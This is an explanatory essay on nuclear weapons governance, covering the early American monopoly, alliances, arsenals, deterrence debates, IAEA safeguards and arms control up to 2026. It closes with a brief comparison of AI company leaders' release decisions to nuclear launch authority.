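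Delivering atomic bombs was harder than making them. *The Soviet Union versus the United States*, a study of the years of American nuclear monopoly, reports that until mid-1948 only about 30 to 35 bombers could carry the weapon, all from one group based in New Mexico. They could reach Soviet targets only from bases abroad. A crew of 39 needed nearly two days to assemble one bomb. When General Curtis LeMay took over Strategic Air Command in late 1948, he ordered a simulated attack, and no crew hit its target. Half of the 303 practice runs missed by more than 10,100 feet (about three kilometres), too far for a Hiroshima-sized bomb to have destroyed its target.

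The Soviet Union had about 175 divisions, 30 to 35 of them in eastern Europe outside its own borders. Britain estimated in March 1949 that the Western countries could muster about ten. American planners expected to lose most of the continent at first and then to bomb Soviet cities and industry for months while they raised an army to retake it.

Stalin was nevertheless careful. He gave up his request for an occupation zone in Japan when Truman refused it, withdrew his troops from Iran in 1946 and did not press his demands on Turkey. He also restrained the French and Italian Communists. *The Soviet Union versus the United States* attributes some of this caution to Soviet leaders' private fear that any war would turn nuclear. The Soviet Union had also just lost more than 20 million people, which gave it good reason to avoid war of any kind.

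Berlin is the hardest case for those who believe the American atomic monopoly was valuable. On 24 June 1948 Stalin cut the land routes to the western half of the city, although he could have waited a year or so for a Soviet bomb. Truman sent B-29 bombers to Britain, none of them equipped to carry atomic weapons, and supplied the city by air. Stalin did not shoot down the transport planes, and he lifted the blockade in May 1949. This fits the idea that he feared escalation, but according to the study, there is little direct evidence that Soviet leaders weighed a nuclear response when making decisions about Berlin.

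The American nuclear monopoly was a poor means of extracting concessions. Carnegie Quarterly's *Stalin & the Bomb* (1995), which summarises David Holloway's history of the Soviet project, says some Western officials hoped to use the bomb as a "master card" over eastern Europe but never worked out how. Stalin expected threats and decided to look unafraid, so he took a harder line than he might have. He also knew from Klaus Fuchs that the Americans had only a handful of bombs.

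Most members of Congress did not know how many atomic bombs the United States had. In a 1949 speech quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile Secrecy* (2010), Senator McMahon asked whether the country had five bombs, fifty or five hundred. He said that only the atomic energy commissioners, senior officers and a few others could answer. Secrecy probably hid the size of the stockpile from American legislators more effectively than from Stalin.

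The American nuclear monopoly probably made Stalin more cautious about starting a war, but there is much less evidence that it changed what he did in places his army already occupied.

### Protection by alliance

Article 51 of the Charter allows countries to defend each other until the Council acts. Its drafters meant it as a stopgap, but governments came to rely on it for their security. The United States, Canada and ten European countries signed the North Atlantic Treaty in April 1949, when the United States was still the only country with nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union and its satellites formed the Warsaw Pact in 1955. The United States also made defence treaties with Japan, South Korea, Australia and others.

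Unlike collective security, an alliance protects only its own members, so other states must find a protector or defend themselves. NATO members promised to treat an armed attack on one as an attack on all, but the promise meant little against the Red Army unless the United States was willing to use nuclear weapons.

That willingness became harder to believe once Soviet bombers and missiles could reach American cities. In 1961, Charles de Gaulle asked Kennedy whether he would trade New York for Paris. The United States responded by keeping troops and nuclear weapons in Europe, so that an invasion would kill Americans from the start and make it hard for a President to stay out. About 100 American nuclear bombs are still there. De Gaulle was not persuaded and built up a French nuclear force instead.

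This arrangement protected allies and probably kept some of them, including West Germany and Japan, from building bombs. They also accepted that one foreign leader would make the most important decision of any war, and at most he promised to consult them if there was time.

Nuclear weapons protect a country from military force better than from economic pressure. Britain already had the bomb when it invaded Egypt with France and Israel in 1956, and Eisenhower made it stop by refusing to support the pound. The Security Council has imposed sanctions on North Korea repeatedly since 2006. When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, its veto stopped the Council from acting, but Article 51 still allowed the United States and its allies to fight for Ukraine. They sent weapons and money instead, and President Biden explained that direct conflict between NATO and Russia would mean a third world war.

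### Permanent seats and nuclear arsenals

The five permanent members of the Security Council received their seats in 1945 as the leading Allies of the Second World War, when only the United States had the bomb. France got its seat largely because Britain wanted another strong country in western Europe, and China because Roosevelt insisted. The Chinese government that signed the Charter never had a nuclear weapon. After retreating to Taiwan, it kept the seat until 1971, seven years after the Communist government in Beijing had tested one. People often think the five have their seats because they have nuclear weapons, probably because the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 recognised as nuclear powers only the countries that had tested by the end of 1966, and these happened to be the same five.

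The warhead estimates below come from the regularly updated *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025) and include retired warheads waiting to be dismantled.

| Country | First nuclear test | Permanent seat | Warheads, early 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Russia (Soviet Union until 1991) | 1949 | Yes | 5,420 |
| United States | 1945 | Yes | 5,042 |
| China | 1964 | Yes | 620 |
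| France | 1960 | Yes | 370 |
| United Kingdom | 1952 | Yes | 225 |
| India | 1974 | No | 190 |
| Pakistan | 1998 | No | 170 |
| Israel | None acknowledged | No | 90 |
| North Korea | 2006 | No | 60 |
| Total | | | 12,187 |

The world's nuclear stockpile peaked at about 70,300 warheads in 1986. The American stockpile had peaked at 31,255 in 1967, according to the U.S. government's *Increasing Transparency in the U.S. Nuclear Weapons Stockpile* (2010).

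Of the 12,187 warheads, about 9,745 are in military stockpiles and the rest are retired. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *World nuclear forces* gives the same totals, but this is weak confirmation because Kristensen and Korda wrote that too. Most of the nine governments publish little or nothing, so the figures for Israel, Pakistan and North Korea are especially uncertain. The total is still falling, but only because the United States and Russia are dismantling old warheads. According to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *World Divided over Nuclear Weapons as Arsenals Grow* (2026), the number of warheads available for use rose in 2025 for the ninth year in a row.

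### The weapon, the rivalry and the secrecy

Rivalry between the great powers explains the collective security system's early failure better than the bomb does, though Dulles blamed the bomb for making the Charter obsolete. The bomb was at most a background factor in the troop talks. Time wrote in 1945 that "at base, the charter is still a Big Power alliance", as helpless as ever when the big powers disagreed. The League of Nations, the UN's predecessor, had also failed to stop Japan in Manchuria and Italy in Ethiopia in the 1930s, before nuclear weapons existed.

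The bomb made the failure of collective security much harder to repair. If the United States and the Soviet Union had reconciled in 1955, they could have supplied the Security Council with troops, but nobody would have wanted to send them against a nuclear-armed country. The bomb also gave more countries the immunity from enforcement that the Charter had meant for five. India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea have no veto, yet the Council would hardly consider invading any of them.

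A lack of oversight had little to do with the turn to alliances. The Senate held public hearings on the North Atlantic Treaty, approved it by 82 votes to 13 in July 1949, and would probably have approved it again.

Holloway thinks earlier openness towards Moscow would not have made much difference either. He thinks Stalin would have wanted a bomb even if Roosevelt or Truman had kept him informed, because the American monopoly worried him and a Soviet bomb was the obvious way to end it. The Wilson Center adds that Stalin wanted the weapon as a mark of great-power status and was less impressed by its military value.

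A different process could have mattered more for the size of the arsenals. Britain, France and for a long time China decided that a few hundred warheads were enough to deter a superpower, so nothing about the weapon itself required 31,000. In the 1960s analysts working for Defense Secretary Robert McNamara estimated what American warheads of one megaton each would do to the Soviet Union. Alain Enthoven and Wayne Smith published the results in *How Much Is Enough?* (1971):

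| Warheads delivered | Share of population killed | Share of industry destroyed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 15% | 59% |
| 200 | 21% | 72% |
| 400 | 30% | 76% |
| 800 | 39% | 77% |

Doubling the attack from 400 warheads to 800 would have destroyed almost no additional industry. The military argued that it also needed to hit Soviet missiles, bombers and headquarters, and that some of its own weapons would not survive a first strike. Those are serious reasons to have more than 400 warheads, but they do not obviously justify tens of thousands, and few people outside the programme had the numbers they needed to say so.

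The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy had the numbers but usually wanted more weapons, so a reviewer would have needed independence as well as access to the numbers. An outside review might also have questioned Eisenhower's advance orders to his commanders, and it might have led the government to try the Fermi–Rabi offer on the hydrogen bomb before Truman went ahead. These changes would not have restored the Charter's system, but they could have resulted in fewer warheads and fewer people able to fire them.

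### Did nuclear weapons keep the peace?

No country has exploded a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945. The political scientist Austin Long calls this "an era of nuclear peace" in *History, Strategy, and Technology* (2026), while acknowledging its crises and close calls. The United States and the Soviet Union also never fought an open war with each other, which is unusual for rivals of their size. Scholars of international relations have long debated whether the bomb kept the peace.

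In *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* (1981), Kenneth Waltz argued that a slow spread of nuclear weapons to more countries might make the world safer. He reasoned that leaders start conventional wars because they can hope to win quickly and cannot be sure how much they would suffer if they lost. Against a nuclear-armed enemy, they can see that the damage could be enormous without having to calculate it exactly. He also argued that a country does not need as many weapons as its rival, provided that some would survive an attack.

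The historian John Lewis Gaddis was more cautious. In *The Long Peace* (1986), he gave several reasons why the United States and the Soviet Union had not gone to war with each other. With only two great powers, each knew whom to watch. Their economies barely depended on each other, so they had little reason to quarrel over trade, and spy satellites made surprise attacks harder to prepare. Nuclear deterrence was another important reason, because it made both governments afraid of escalation.

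In a 1988 article on the "essential irrelevance" of nuclear weapons, John Mueller argued that the bomb made hardly any difference because the great powers had already learned from the Second World War what another such war would be like. He added that the winners were fairly content with what they had, and that Soviet leaders preferred subversion and revolution to invasion. He compared nuclear war to jumping from a fiftieth-floor window and conventional world war to jumping from the fifth floor, because the first is worse but sensible people avoid both.

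The memory of the First World War did not prevent the Second, which counts against Mueller's argument. Robert Jervis, replying to him the same year, pointed out that a leader can imagine winning even a terrible conventional war, whereas in a large nuclear war both sides would lose almost everything, possibly within hours. Mueller is more convincing about the first few years, when the United States had too few bombs to win a war with them and Stalin was cautious anyway. By the Cuban crisis of 1962, Kennedy and Khrushchev both plainly feared nuclear war, and their letters make it hard to conclude that the weapons were irrelevant.

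Deterrence cannot explain why nuclear-armed countries have not used the bomb against enemies who could not reply in kind. Nina Tannenwald's *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007) examines this question through American decisions in Korea, Vietnam and the 1991 Gulf War. She found that officials increasingly treated nuclear use as something a civilised country does not do, whatever its military merits. Some resented the taboo, and in 1953 Eisenhower and Dulles agreed that they would somehow have to destroy it. They failed, and Tannenwald attributes much of the taboo's survival to public opinion, the peace movement and countries without the bomb.

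Other explanations fit some of her cases. In Korea, American commanders had few suitable targets and wanted to save scarce bombs for a war with the Soviet Union. The taboo may also be weaker among voters than she supposed. Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino reported in 2017 that nearly 60 per cent of Americans in a survey approved of a nuclear strike killing 100,000 Iranian civilians if the alternative was an invasion that would kill 20,000 American soldiers. People may take less care over a survey answer than over a real decision about war, but the result gives reason to doubt that more democratic control would always mean more restraint.

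### Near-uses in 1962 and 1983

Deterrence depends partly on danger that nobody fully controls. In *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors*, Kluth recalls the strategist Thomas Schelling's image of two enemies holding matches in a room full of petrol. Neither can credibly threaten to burn the room down on purpose, but each can frighten the other into giving way by making a fire more likely. Schelling called this a "threat that leaves something to chance". If he was right, deterrence in a crisis inherently involves some risk of accidental war.

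On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American destroyers dropped small practice charges to force a Soviet submarine, B-59, to the surface. The Americans did not know that the submarine carried a nuclear torpedo. Its crew was overheated, exhausted and out of contact with Moscow. According to Vadim Orlov, an officer on board, the captain thought war might have started and ordered the torpedo made ready. Vasili Arkhipov, a senior officer who happened to be aboard, helped calm him down. Other veterans of the mission have disputed how close the captain came to firing.

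The same day, Soviet officers in Cuba shot down an American spy plane without permission from Moscow. The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to bomb and invade the island. They did not know that Soviet forces there had nearly 100 short-range nuclear weapons to use against an invasion.

In September 1983 a Soviet warning computer reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He reasoned that a real attack would involve far more than five missiles, and he did not trust the new system. The satellites had apparently mistaken sunlight reflected from high clouds for rocket engines. Popular accounts often overstate Petrov's role by saying he saved the world single-handed. His superiors would still have had to decide what to do, and ground radar would have shown nothing. But US-Soviet relations were very bad that month, and his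 superiors would have had only minutes to decide.

Two months later NATO rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer. Some Soviet aircraft in East Germany and Poland went on higher alert. An American intelligence review in 1990 concluded that the danger had been real, although several historians now doubt that Soviet leaders ever expected an attack.

Defenders of deterrence reply that in all these cases people stepped back because they feared nuclear war. This is true of Kennedy and Khrushchev, who made a deal, but that fear does not explain why Arkhipov was on B-59 rather than on one of the other three submarines.

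The long peace is also weaker evidence of safety than it looks. If the chance of nuclear war had been 1 per cent every year since 1945, the chance of getting through 81 years without one would be about 44 per cent (0.99 to the power of 81). It would be about 19 per cent with a yearly risk of 2 per cent, and under 2 per cent with a yearly risk of 5 per cent. The record therefore makes a very high risk unlikely, but it is consistent with both a safe arrangement and one with a 1 per cent chance of disaster each year.

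### Countries without the bomb

More than 180 countries have no nuclear weapons. Some, such as Japan, Poland and Australia, rely on the nuclear weapons of their allies. The Ban Monitor counts 42 countries that are giving nuclear weapons a larger role in their defence, and since only nine countries have such weapons, at least 33 of the 42 have none. Most of the other countries without nuclear weapons have never accepted that someone else's deterrent makes them safer. In April 1954, a month after the Castle Bravo test, the Indian Prime Minister Jawaharlal Nehru called for a halt to nuclear testing and pointed out that Asia and its peoples always seemed to be close to the explosions.

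Countries that had no part in a nuclear war would also suffer from it. Lili Xia and colleagues estimated in *Nature Food* in 2022 that smoke from burning cities could block enough sunlight to starve more than two billion people after a war between India and Pakistan, and more than five billion after one between the United States and Russia. The amount of smoke is uncertain, and other researchers have produced much lower figures. Even if only a small fraction of these deaths occurred, most would be among people whose governments had not been consulted.

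These countries first sought a legal opinion. At the General Assembly's request, the International Court of Justice advised in 1996 that using nuclear weapons would generally break the law of war. But the judges split seven to seven, and the court's president cast the deciding vote for a text that left open whether a country could use them when its own survival was at stake.

In July 2017 a UN conference adopted the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons by 122 votes to one. The treaty bans developing, testing, possessing, using or threatening to use nuclear weapons, and requires its members to help victims of past use and testing. It took effect in January 2021. The negotiators did not need the nuclear powers' agreement, because the Security Council had no part in approving the treaty and it binds only the countries that join. By December 2026 it had 75 parties and 26 other signatories.

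All nine nuclear-armed countries boycotted the first review conference of the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which ended in New York on 4 December 2026. *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons*, an Associated Press report published by WPXI, says that the parties agreed on a programme to match communities harmed by more than 2,000 nuclear tests with offers of help, but put off creating a trust fund to pay for it. UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the conference that nuclear weapons "do not make us safer", according to allAfrica's *'Nuclear Weapons Do Not Make Us Safer'* (2026).

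Critics say that a ban without the nuclear powers cannot remove any warheads, and that it puts more pressure on democracies, where campaigners can use it, than on Russia, China or North Korea. NATO governments add that they cannot join while they depend on American nuclear weapons. The treaty's supporters answer that earlier bans on landmines and cluster bombs changed the behaviour of some countries that never signed. It is reasonable to hope for a similar effect here, but no government considers landmines as vital to its survival as some consider nuclear weapons. The treaty's parties represent the people a nuclear war would affect much better than the Security Council does, but they have no power to stop such a war.

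## What international oversight was built later, and how well has it worked?

International inspectors are good at checking the nuclear material that countries declare. They have had much more trouble finding what countries hide, and they have almost no authority over the nine governments that have nuclear weapons. Their system developed after the Baruch Plan failed, and it uses an arrangement that the American consultants rejected in 1946, in which countries run their own plants and inspectors check on them.

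### From Atoms for Peace to the Non-Proliferation Treaty

On 8 December 1953, Eisenhower proposed to the UN General Assembly that the countries with nuclear material give some of it to a new international agency. The agency would guard the material and distribute it for power stations, medicine and farming. This would leave less for bombs, and the countries could start without first agreeing on inspections. The proposal became known as Atoms for Peace.

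The shared stockpile never became significant, because the United States preferred to supply reactors and fuel directly to friendly countries. But the agency was founded in 1957, as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The Office of Technology Assessment's *Nuclear Safeguards and the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1995), a study for the U.S. Congress, describes its two jobs. It was to "accelerate and enlarge" the peaceful contribution of atomic energy, and it could agree with governments on safeguards to check that nuclear material was not used in weapons.

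Helping countries use nuclear technology peacefully could make it harder to stop them from building weapons. In 1974 India exploded a nuclear device made with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied in return for a promise of peaceful use. The reactor used American heavy water. India said the explosion was peaceful.

Early safeguards covered only the particular reactors and materials that a supplier or owner had agreed to put under them. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which took effect in 1970, went much further:

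- Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them, and to accept IAEA safeguards on all their nuclear material.
- The five countries that had already tested promised not to pass weapons on, and to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.
- All parties kept the right to use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes.

The treaty has 191 parties. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and any party can leave with three months' notice.

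The five recognised nuclear powers don't have to accept inspections. They have volunteered some facilities for inspection but can withdraw material from safeguards, as Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* explains. India, Israel and Pakistan allow inspectors to see only specified items. North Korea has admitted no inspectors since 2009. Even a country that accepts full safeguards can exempt fuel for naval reactors, because the Non-Proliferation Treaty bans nuclear explosives but not other military uses.

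### How inspectors look for missing plutonium

Safeguards work much like a financial audit:

1. The government gives the IAEA the design of each facility and regular accounts of the nuclear material in it.
2. The operator measures what comes in and goes out, and usually takes a full inventory once a year.
3. Inspectors compare the accounts with shipping documents and operating records, count items and measure a sample of them again.
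4. Between visits, seals reveal whether anyone has opened a container, and cameras record what moves.

Checking that no nuclear material is missing is fairly easy at most reactors, because the fuel comes in numbered assemblies that inspectors can count. It is harder at plants that handle uranium or plutonium as liquid, gas or powder, because operators have to measure the material and some of it sticks to the pipes.

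The IAEA plans its inspections around a "significant quantity", which is roughly the amount of nuclear material that could be enough to make a bomb. The table combines the detection goals in Lyman's *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?* (2005) with figures from the IAEA's safeguards glossary.

| Material | Significant quantity | Time to turn it into bomb parts | Goal for detecting a loss |
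| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | 7 to 10 days if metal, 1 to 3 weeks if oxide | One month |
| Highly enriched uranium | 25 kg of uranium-235 | The same | One month |
| Either of these in spent fuel | The same amounts | 1 to 3 months | Three months |
| Low-enriched or natural uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3 to 12 months | One year |

A significant quantity allows for material lost in manufacturing, so it is not the same as a critical mass. The Nagasaki bomb used less plutonium than a significant quantity, and a modern design might need less still. The US Department of Energy uses a figure of four kilograms, according to Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*. Moore estimates that if the IAEA adopted that figure, it would have to inspect about twice as often, and its members would have to pay for the extra inspections.

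The central calculation is the material balance. Suppose a plant starts the year with 100 kilograms of plutonium, receives 500 and ships 480. Its closing stock should be 120 kilograms, but the operators measure 117:

100 + 500 − 480 − 117 = 3 kilograms unaccounted for

Three kilograms of plutonium missing from a plant's accounts might have been stolen, but the gap is more likely to come from material left in the pipes or from measurement error. If the overall uncertainty is 1 per cent of the plutonium received, or five kilograms, a gap of three is unremarkable.

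The same percentage uncertainty is far more serious at a big plant. Reprocessing plants dissolve spent reactor fuel and extract its plutonium. The International Panel on Fissile Materials (IPFM) says that Japan's Rokkasho plant was designed to separate about eight tonnes a year. The IAEA's expected uncertainty for this kind of plant is 1 per cent, which at Rokkasho is about 80 kilograms a year, or ten significant quantities.

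Inspectors can't treat every shortfall as a theft. To limit false alarms to one year in 20, they have to ignore any shortfall below about 132 kilograms (1.645 times 80). The table shows how often a real loss would then set off the alarm, assuming that errors follow a normal distribution and that inspectors have only the annual balance as evidence.

| Plutonium actually removed in a year | Significant quantities | Chance of an alarm |
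| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 | 5% |
| 8 kg | 1 | 6% |
| 80 kg | 10 | 26% |
| 132 kg | 16 | 50% |
| 263 kg | 33 | 95% |

Removing enough plutonium for a bomb from Japan's Rokkasho reprocessing plant would hardly change the odds of inspectors detecting a loss. In 1990 Marvin Miller of MIT estimated that a loss there would have to reach 246 kilograms before inspectors could be 95 per cent sure of detecting it.

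Drawing up a balance every week would make much smaller losses detectable. Only about 154 kilograms would pass through the plant between balances, and the same formula gives a detectable loss of about five kilograms. But *Can the IAEA Safeguard Fuel-Cycle Facilities?* (Kuperman, Sokolow and Lyman, 2014) points out that a full inventory of a large plant takes about a week. Operators therefore have to estimate what is in the equipment while it runs, which is less accurate. Seals and cameras also help. The Office of Technology Assessment argued that judging safeguards by measurement errors alone underestimates them, though it could not say by how much.

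Large gaps in plutonium accounting have occurred. By 1994 the operator of a fuel plant at Tokai in Japan could not account for about 69 kilograms of plutonium. The IAEA wanted the operator to cut open the sealed work boxes and recover the powder stuck inside, but the operator refused until an American campaign group publicised the dispute. The clean-out cost 100 million dollars and reduced the gap to under ten kilograms. In 2005 staff at Thorp, a British reprocessing plant, discovered that a broken pipe had been leaking inside the building for about eight months, spilling liquid that contained some 190 kilograms of plutonium. The accounting staff noticed the problem before the safety staff did.

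This weakness affects few facilities. Kuperman and colleagues counted eight commercial plants separating plutonium or making fuel from it, while the IAEA inspects more than 1,400 facilities. A government that wanted a bomb might also prefer to build a plant in secret.

### Iraq, North Korea and the Additional Protocol

Iraq belonged to the NPT and accepted regular IAEA inspections. After its defeat in the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors with much wider powers from the Security Council found a very large secret weapons programme, some of it close to buildings the IAEA had been inspecting for years. The regular inspections had checked the material Iraq declared. Until then, the IAEA's members had given it neither the money nor the political support to look for anything else.

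The IAEA responded with a stronger agreement, the Additional Protocol, which its board approved in 1997. Countries that accept it must report on uranium mining, research and exports of equipment as well as on nuclear material. Inspectors can visit more places at short notice and wipe surfaces for traces of uranium or plutonium. The protocol is voluntary, and by the IAEA's count it is in force in 136 countries.

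Even with these powers, the IAEA cannot promise to find every secret plant, as its own head of safeguards has conceded. It relies heavily on intelligence from its members. Where it finds no sign of hidden activity, it may inspect the declared sites less often. Kuperman and colleagues think this is a mistake because it assumes that inspectors would have found a hidden plant if there were one.

Industrial secrecy also hinders inspections, as the consultants of 1946 predicted. When inspectors arrived at Brazil's Resende enrichment plant in 2004, they found much of it behind walls and coverings. Brazil said it was protecting its technology and reached an agreement with the IAEA later that year.

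The inspectors did well in North Korea, but their discovery achieved little. In 1992 North Korea told the IAEA that it had separated a small amount of plutonium only once, but the inspectors' samples indicated that it had done so more than once. American satellite photographs showed two sites that appeared to hold waste from this work. When the IAEA asked to see them, North Korea refused and announced that it was leaving the NPT.

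The IAEA took the matter to the Security Council, which merely urged North Korea to cooperate, partly because China opposed sanctions. A deal with the United States froze the programme in 1994 but collapsed in 2002. North Korea left the treaty the next year and tested a bomb in 2006.

These cases fit a pattern that Allison and Herzog (2025) describe in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*. Detection improves in bursts, usually after a crisis has exposed what the old methods missed.

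### Why some countries gave up

In 1963 Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons during the 1970s. There are nine today, and several countries have abandoned programmes or given up weapons. Sweden and South Africa are two of them. These are some others:

| Country | What it gave up | Main pressures | Part played by inspection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| South Korea | A secret programme, in the 1970s | The United States threatened to reconsider its protection | Small |
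| Taiwan | Work on plutonium, in the 1970s and again in 1988 | American demands, helped by an informer inside the programme | Inspectors raised suspicions in the 1970s |
| Argentina and Brazil | Rival programmes, around 1990 | Cost, civilian governments and better relations | Each inspects the other through a joint agency |
| Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine | Soviet warheads on their soil, by 1996 | American and Russian pressure, money and security assurances | Confirmed that remaining material was peaceful |
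| Libya | Centrifuges and bomb plans, in 2003 | Sanctions, fear of attack and the interception of a shipment | Checked the dismantling |

Scholars disagree about what has done most to limit the spread of nuclear weapons. In *Stopping the Bomb* (2018), Nicholas Miller gives much of the credit to the threat of American sanctions, which deterred countries that depended on American trade or protection. Etel Solingen's *Nuclear Logics* (2007) emphasises domestic politics, arguing that leaders who wanted foreign investment and trade had too much to lose from building a bomb. Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu reported in 2016 that joining the NPT reduced the likelihood of a weapons programme, even after accounting for the fact that countries with little interest in the bomb are more likely to join.

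Pressure and cost seem to explain most of the decisions in the table better than inspection does, but inspection made those decisions easier to accept. Argentina could safely stop only if it knew that Brazil had stopped too, and South Africa could hardly have convinced its neighbours that it had disarmed without outsiders checking its records. Later events have made such decisions look riskier. Rebels with NATO air support overthrew Libya's government in 2011, and Russia, which had promised to respect Ukraine's borders, invaded it in 2014 and 2022.

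### When the superpowers inspected each other

The IAEA has had almost nothing to do with the American and Russian arsenals. The two governments limited them through treaties with each other, and for the first 15 years they mostly checked compliance by satellite. Their 1972 agreements limited missile launchers and missile defences, which they could count from space, and each side promised not to interfere with the other's satellites.

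Soviet leaders had resisted foreign inspectors since Stalin's time, but Mikhail Gorbachev accepted them. The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty eliminated 2,692 missiles. Inspectors watched their destruction, and the United States and the Soviet Union each stationed a permanent team outside one of the other's missile factories. American negotiators had first demanded the right to inspect any suspicious site at any time. They dropped this demand when the Soviets seemed willing to agree, because American defence companies and intelligence agencies did not want Soviet inspectors at their sites.

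New START, which took effect in 2011, was the last of these treaties. It limited each side to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year. At a missile base, the hosts told the inspectors how many warheads each missile carried, and the inspectors picked a missile to check. The hosts opened it with the warheads under covers, so the inspectors could count them without learning their design.

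This reassured one side without endangering the other, partly because long-range missiles are large, few in number and hard to mistake for anything civilian. New START did not limit short-range weapons or warheads in storage.

These treaties helped shrink the two arsenals, but so did the end of the Cold War and the decisions by Gorbachev and the first President Bush in 1991 to withdraw thousands of short-range weapons without a treaty. Inspections under New START stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in February 2023, citing American support for Ukraine.

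### The position in 2026

New START expired in February 2026 with nothing to replace it, leaving the two largest arsenals without treaty limits. Russia offered to keep to the treaty's limits for another year. Kimball (2026), who runs the Arms Control Association, a campaign group, writes in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* that the American government has since failed to engage constructively with Russia or China. American officials say they have proposed talks and that these should include China, whose arsenal is growing. China replies that the United States is trying to shift its own responsibilities onto a country with far fewer warheads.

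The NPT's parties meet every five years or so to review it. The latest conference ended in New York on 22 May 2026 without an agreed document, the third failure in a row. In *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, Flatoff and Kimball (2026) report that a major obstacle was the draft's statement that Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". The United States insisted on keeping it, but Iran refused to accept it and objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear facilities.

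Besides Iran, Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) blames the five recognised nuclear powers for resisting serious talks on disarmament. Despite their quarrels, the five worked together to remove specific commitments from the draft. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) lists language that negotiators dropped or weakened, including passages on no first use, a successor to New START and human control over nuclear weapons. The final draft, which was not adopted, included a modest step towards accountability: the five would have discussed their national reports with the other parties at the next conference, in 2031.

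Iran is the IAEA's worst current problem. Before Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, the agency estimated that the country had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60 per cent. That stock contains about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities, although Iran would probably enrich it further before making a weapon. Inspectors left by the end of June. Since a second war began in February 2026, they have had access only to the Bushehr power station.

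The agency does not know where the uranium is now. It has never seen an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared on 12 June 2025, because the bombing started on the day inspectors were due to visit. In November 2026 it reported that it could not rule out that Iran had diverted nuclear material, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*. This is not evidence that Iran has diverted any, as Libnanews' *Iran* (2026) notes.

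Iran's deputy foreign minister says inspectors cannot return to the damaged sites until the war has ended permanently and Iran's conditions have been met, according to the newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat. The United States and Britain reply that Iran was failing to cooperate long before the bombing, and the IAEA says access is a legal obligation. Both points are correct, but the attacks have damaged the inspection system. A country that lets inspectors in must now consider that its enemies may bomb what it declares. This risk was one of the Soviet objections to the Baruch Plan's survey of uranium.

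### The IAEA and the four tests

The IAEA is well informed about declared nuclear material. Its inspectors spent more than 14,000 days in the field in one year and drew conclusions for 179 countries, according to Yeni Şafak's *IAEA urges Iran to grant nuclear inspectors immediate access*. The agency knows much less about hidden plants, and very little about the nuclear powers' weapons programmes.

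The IAEA does not own or run the plants it inspects, so it is independent of them. It is less independent of its member states, which control its budget and supply much of its intelligence. For years from 1985, they gave it more work with almost no real growth in funding. The IAEA also promotes nuclear energy, and a similar combination of roles contributed to the abolition of the American Atomic Energy Commission. The conflict of interest seems milder at the IAEA, because exposing cheating would harm the nuclear industry less than a bomb made from the industry's plutonium would.

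The IAEA cannot shut a plant or force its way into one. Its board of 35 governments can vote to find a country in breach, and no member has a veto. In September 2026 the board referred Iran to the UN Security Council, where Russia and China can veto sanctions or the use of force. When the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, briefed the Council on Iran, both countries voted against even adopting the agenda. They lost because the veto does not cover procedural votes.

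On the fourth test, the IAEA does better than any national body because its members include most of the countries that a new nuclear power might threaten. Governments without nuclear weapons can vote on whether Iran has broken its promises, but they have no comparable way to judge whether the five recognised nuclear powers have kept theirs. No agency inspects progress towards disarmament, and the five can block any criticism at review conferences, which work by consensus.

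## What parallels are drawn with control over AI development?

People who compare AI with the bomb mostly point to four resemblances. A few people control the most advanced systems, fear of a rival makes them hurry, outsiders find out late, and the best-informed critics work for the organisations they criticise. All four hold to some extent, and the fear of rivals is probably the closest parallel. Dissent is the weakest, because AI employees can publish objections that the scientists of 1945 could only send up through General Groves.

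### Launch orders and release decisions

Only a handful of companies develop frontier AI models, and most are American. They include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI. In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, published by War on the Rocks in September 2026, Gibbons compares the heads of these companies with an American president who has sole authority over nuclear weapons. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic cannot kill huge numbers of people in half an hour, she writes, but each can decide to release a model that might eventually harm millions. The harm would come through other people, such as someone who used the model to develop a biological weapon or attack power supplies.

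Gibbons finds the comparison useful as a warning against giving one person so much responsibility, but she thinks the two cases differ in their safeguards. Voters elect the President, Congress can impeach him, and officers can refuse an illegal order. AI executives are unelected and answer to investors and shareholders, and she sees few consequences for a company that strays from its public-spirited mission statement. She also cites a June 2026 essay in which Amodei called for the government to be able to stop the deployment of risky models, and she reads that call as an argument against his own sole authority.

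She is right about elections, though the safeguards on a President are weaker than her list suggests. The stronger argument against the executives is that, unlike a President under attack, they never have to decide within minutes, so someone else nearly always has time to check a decision to release a model.

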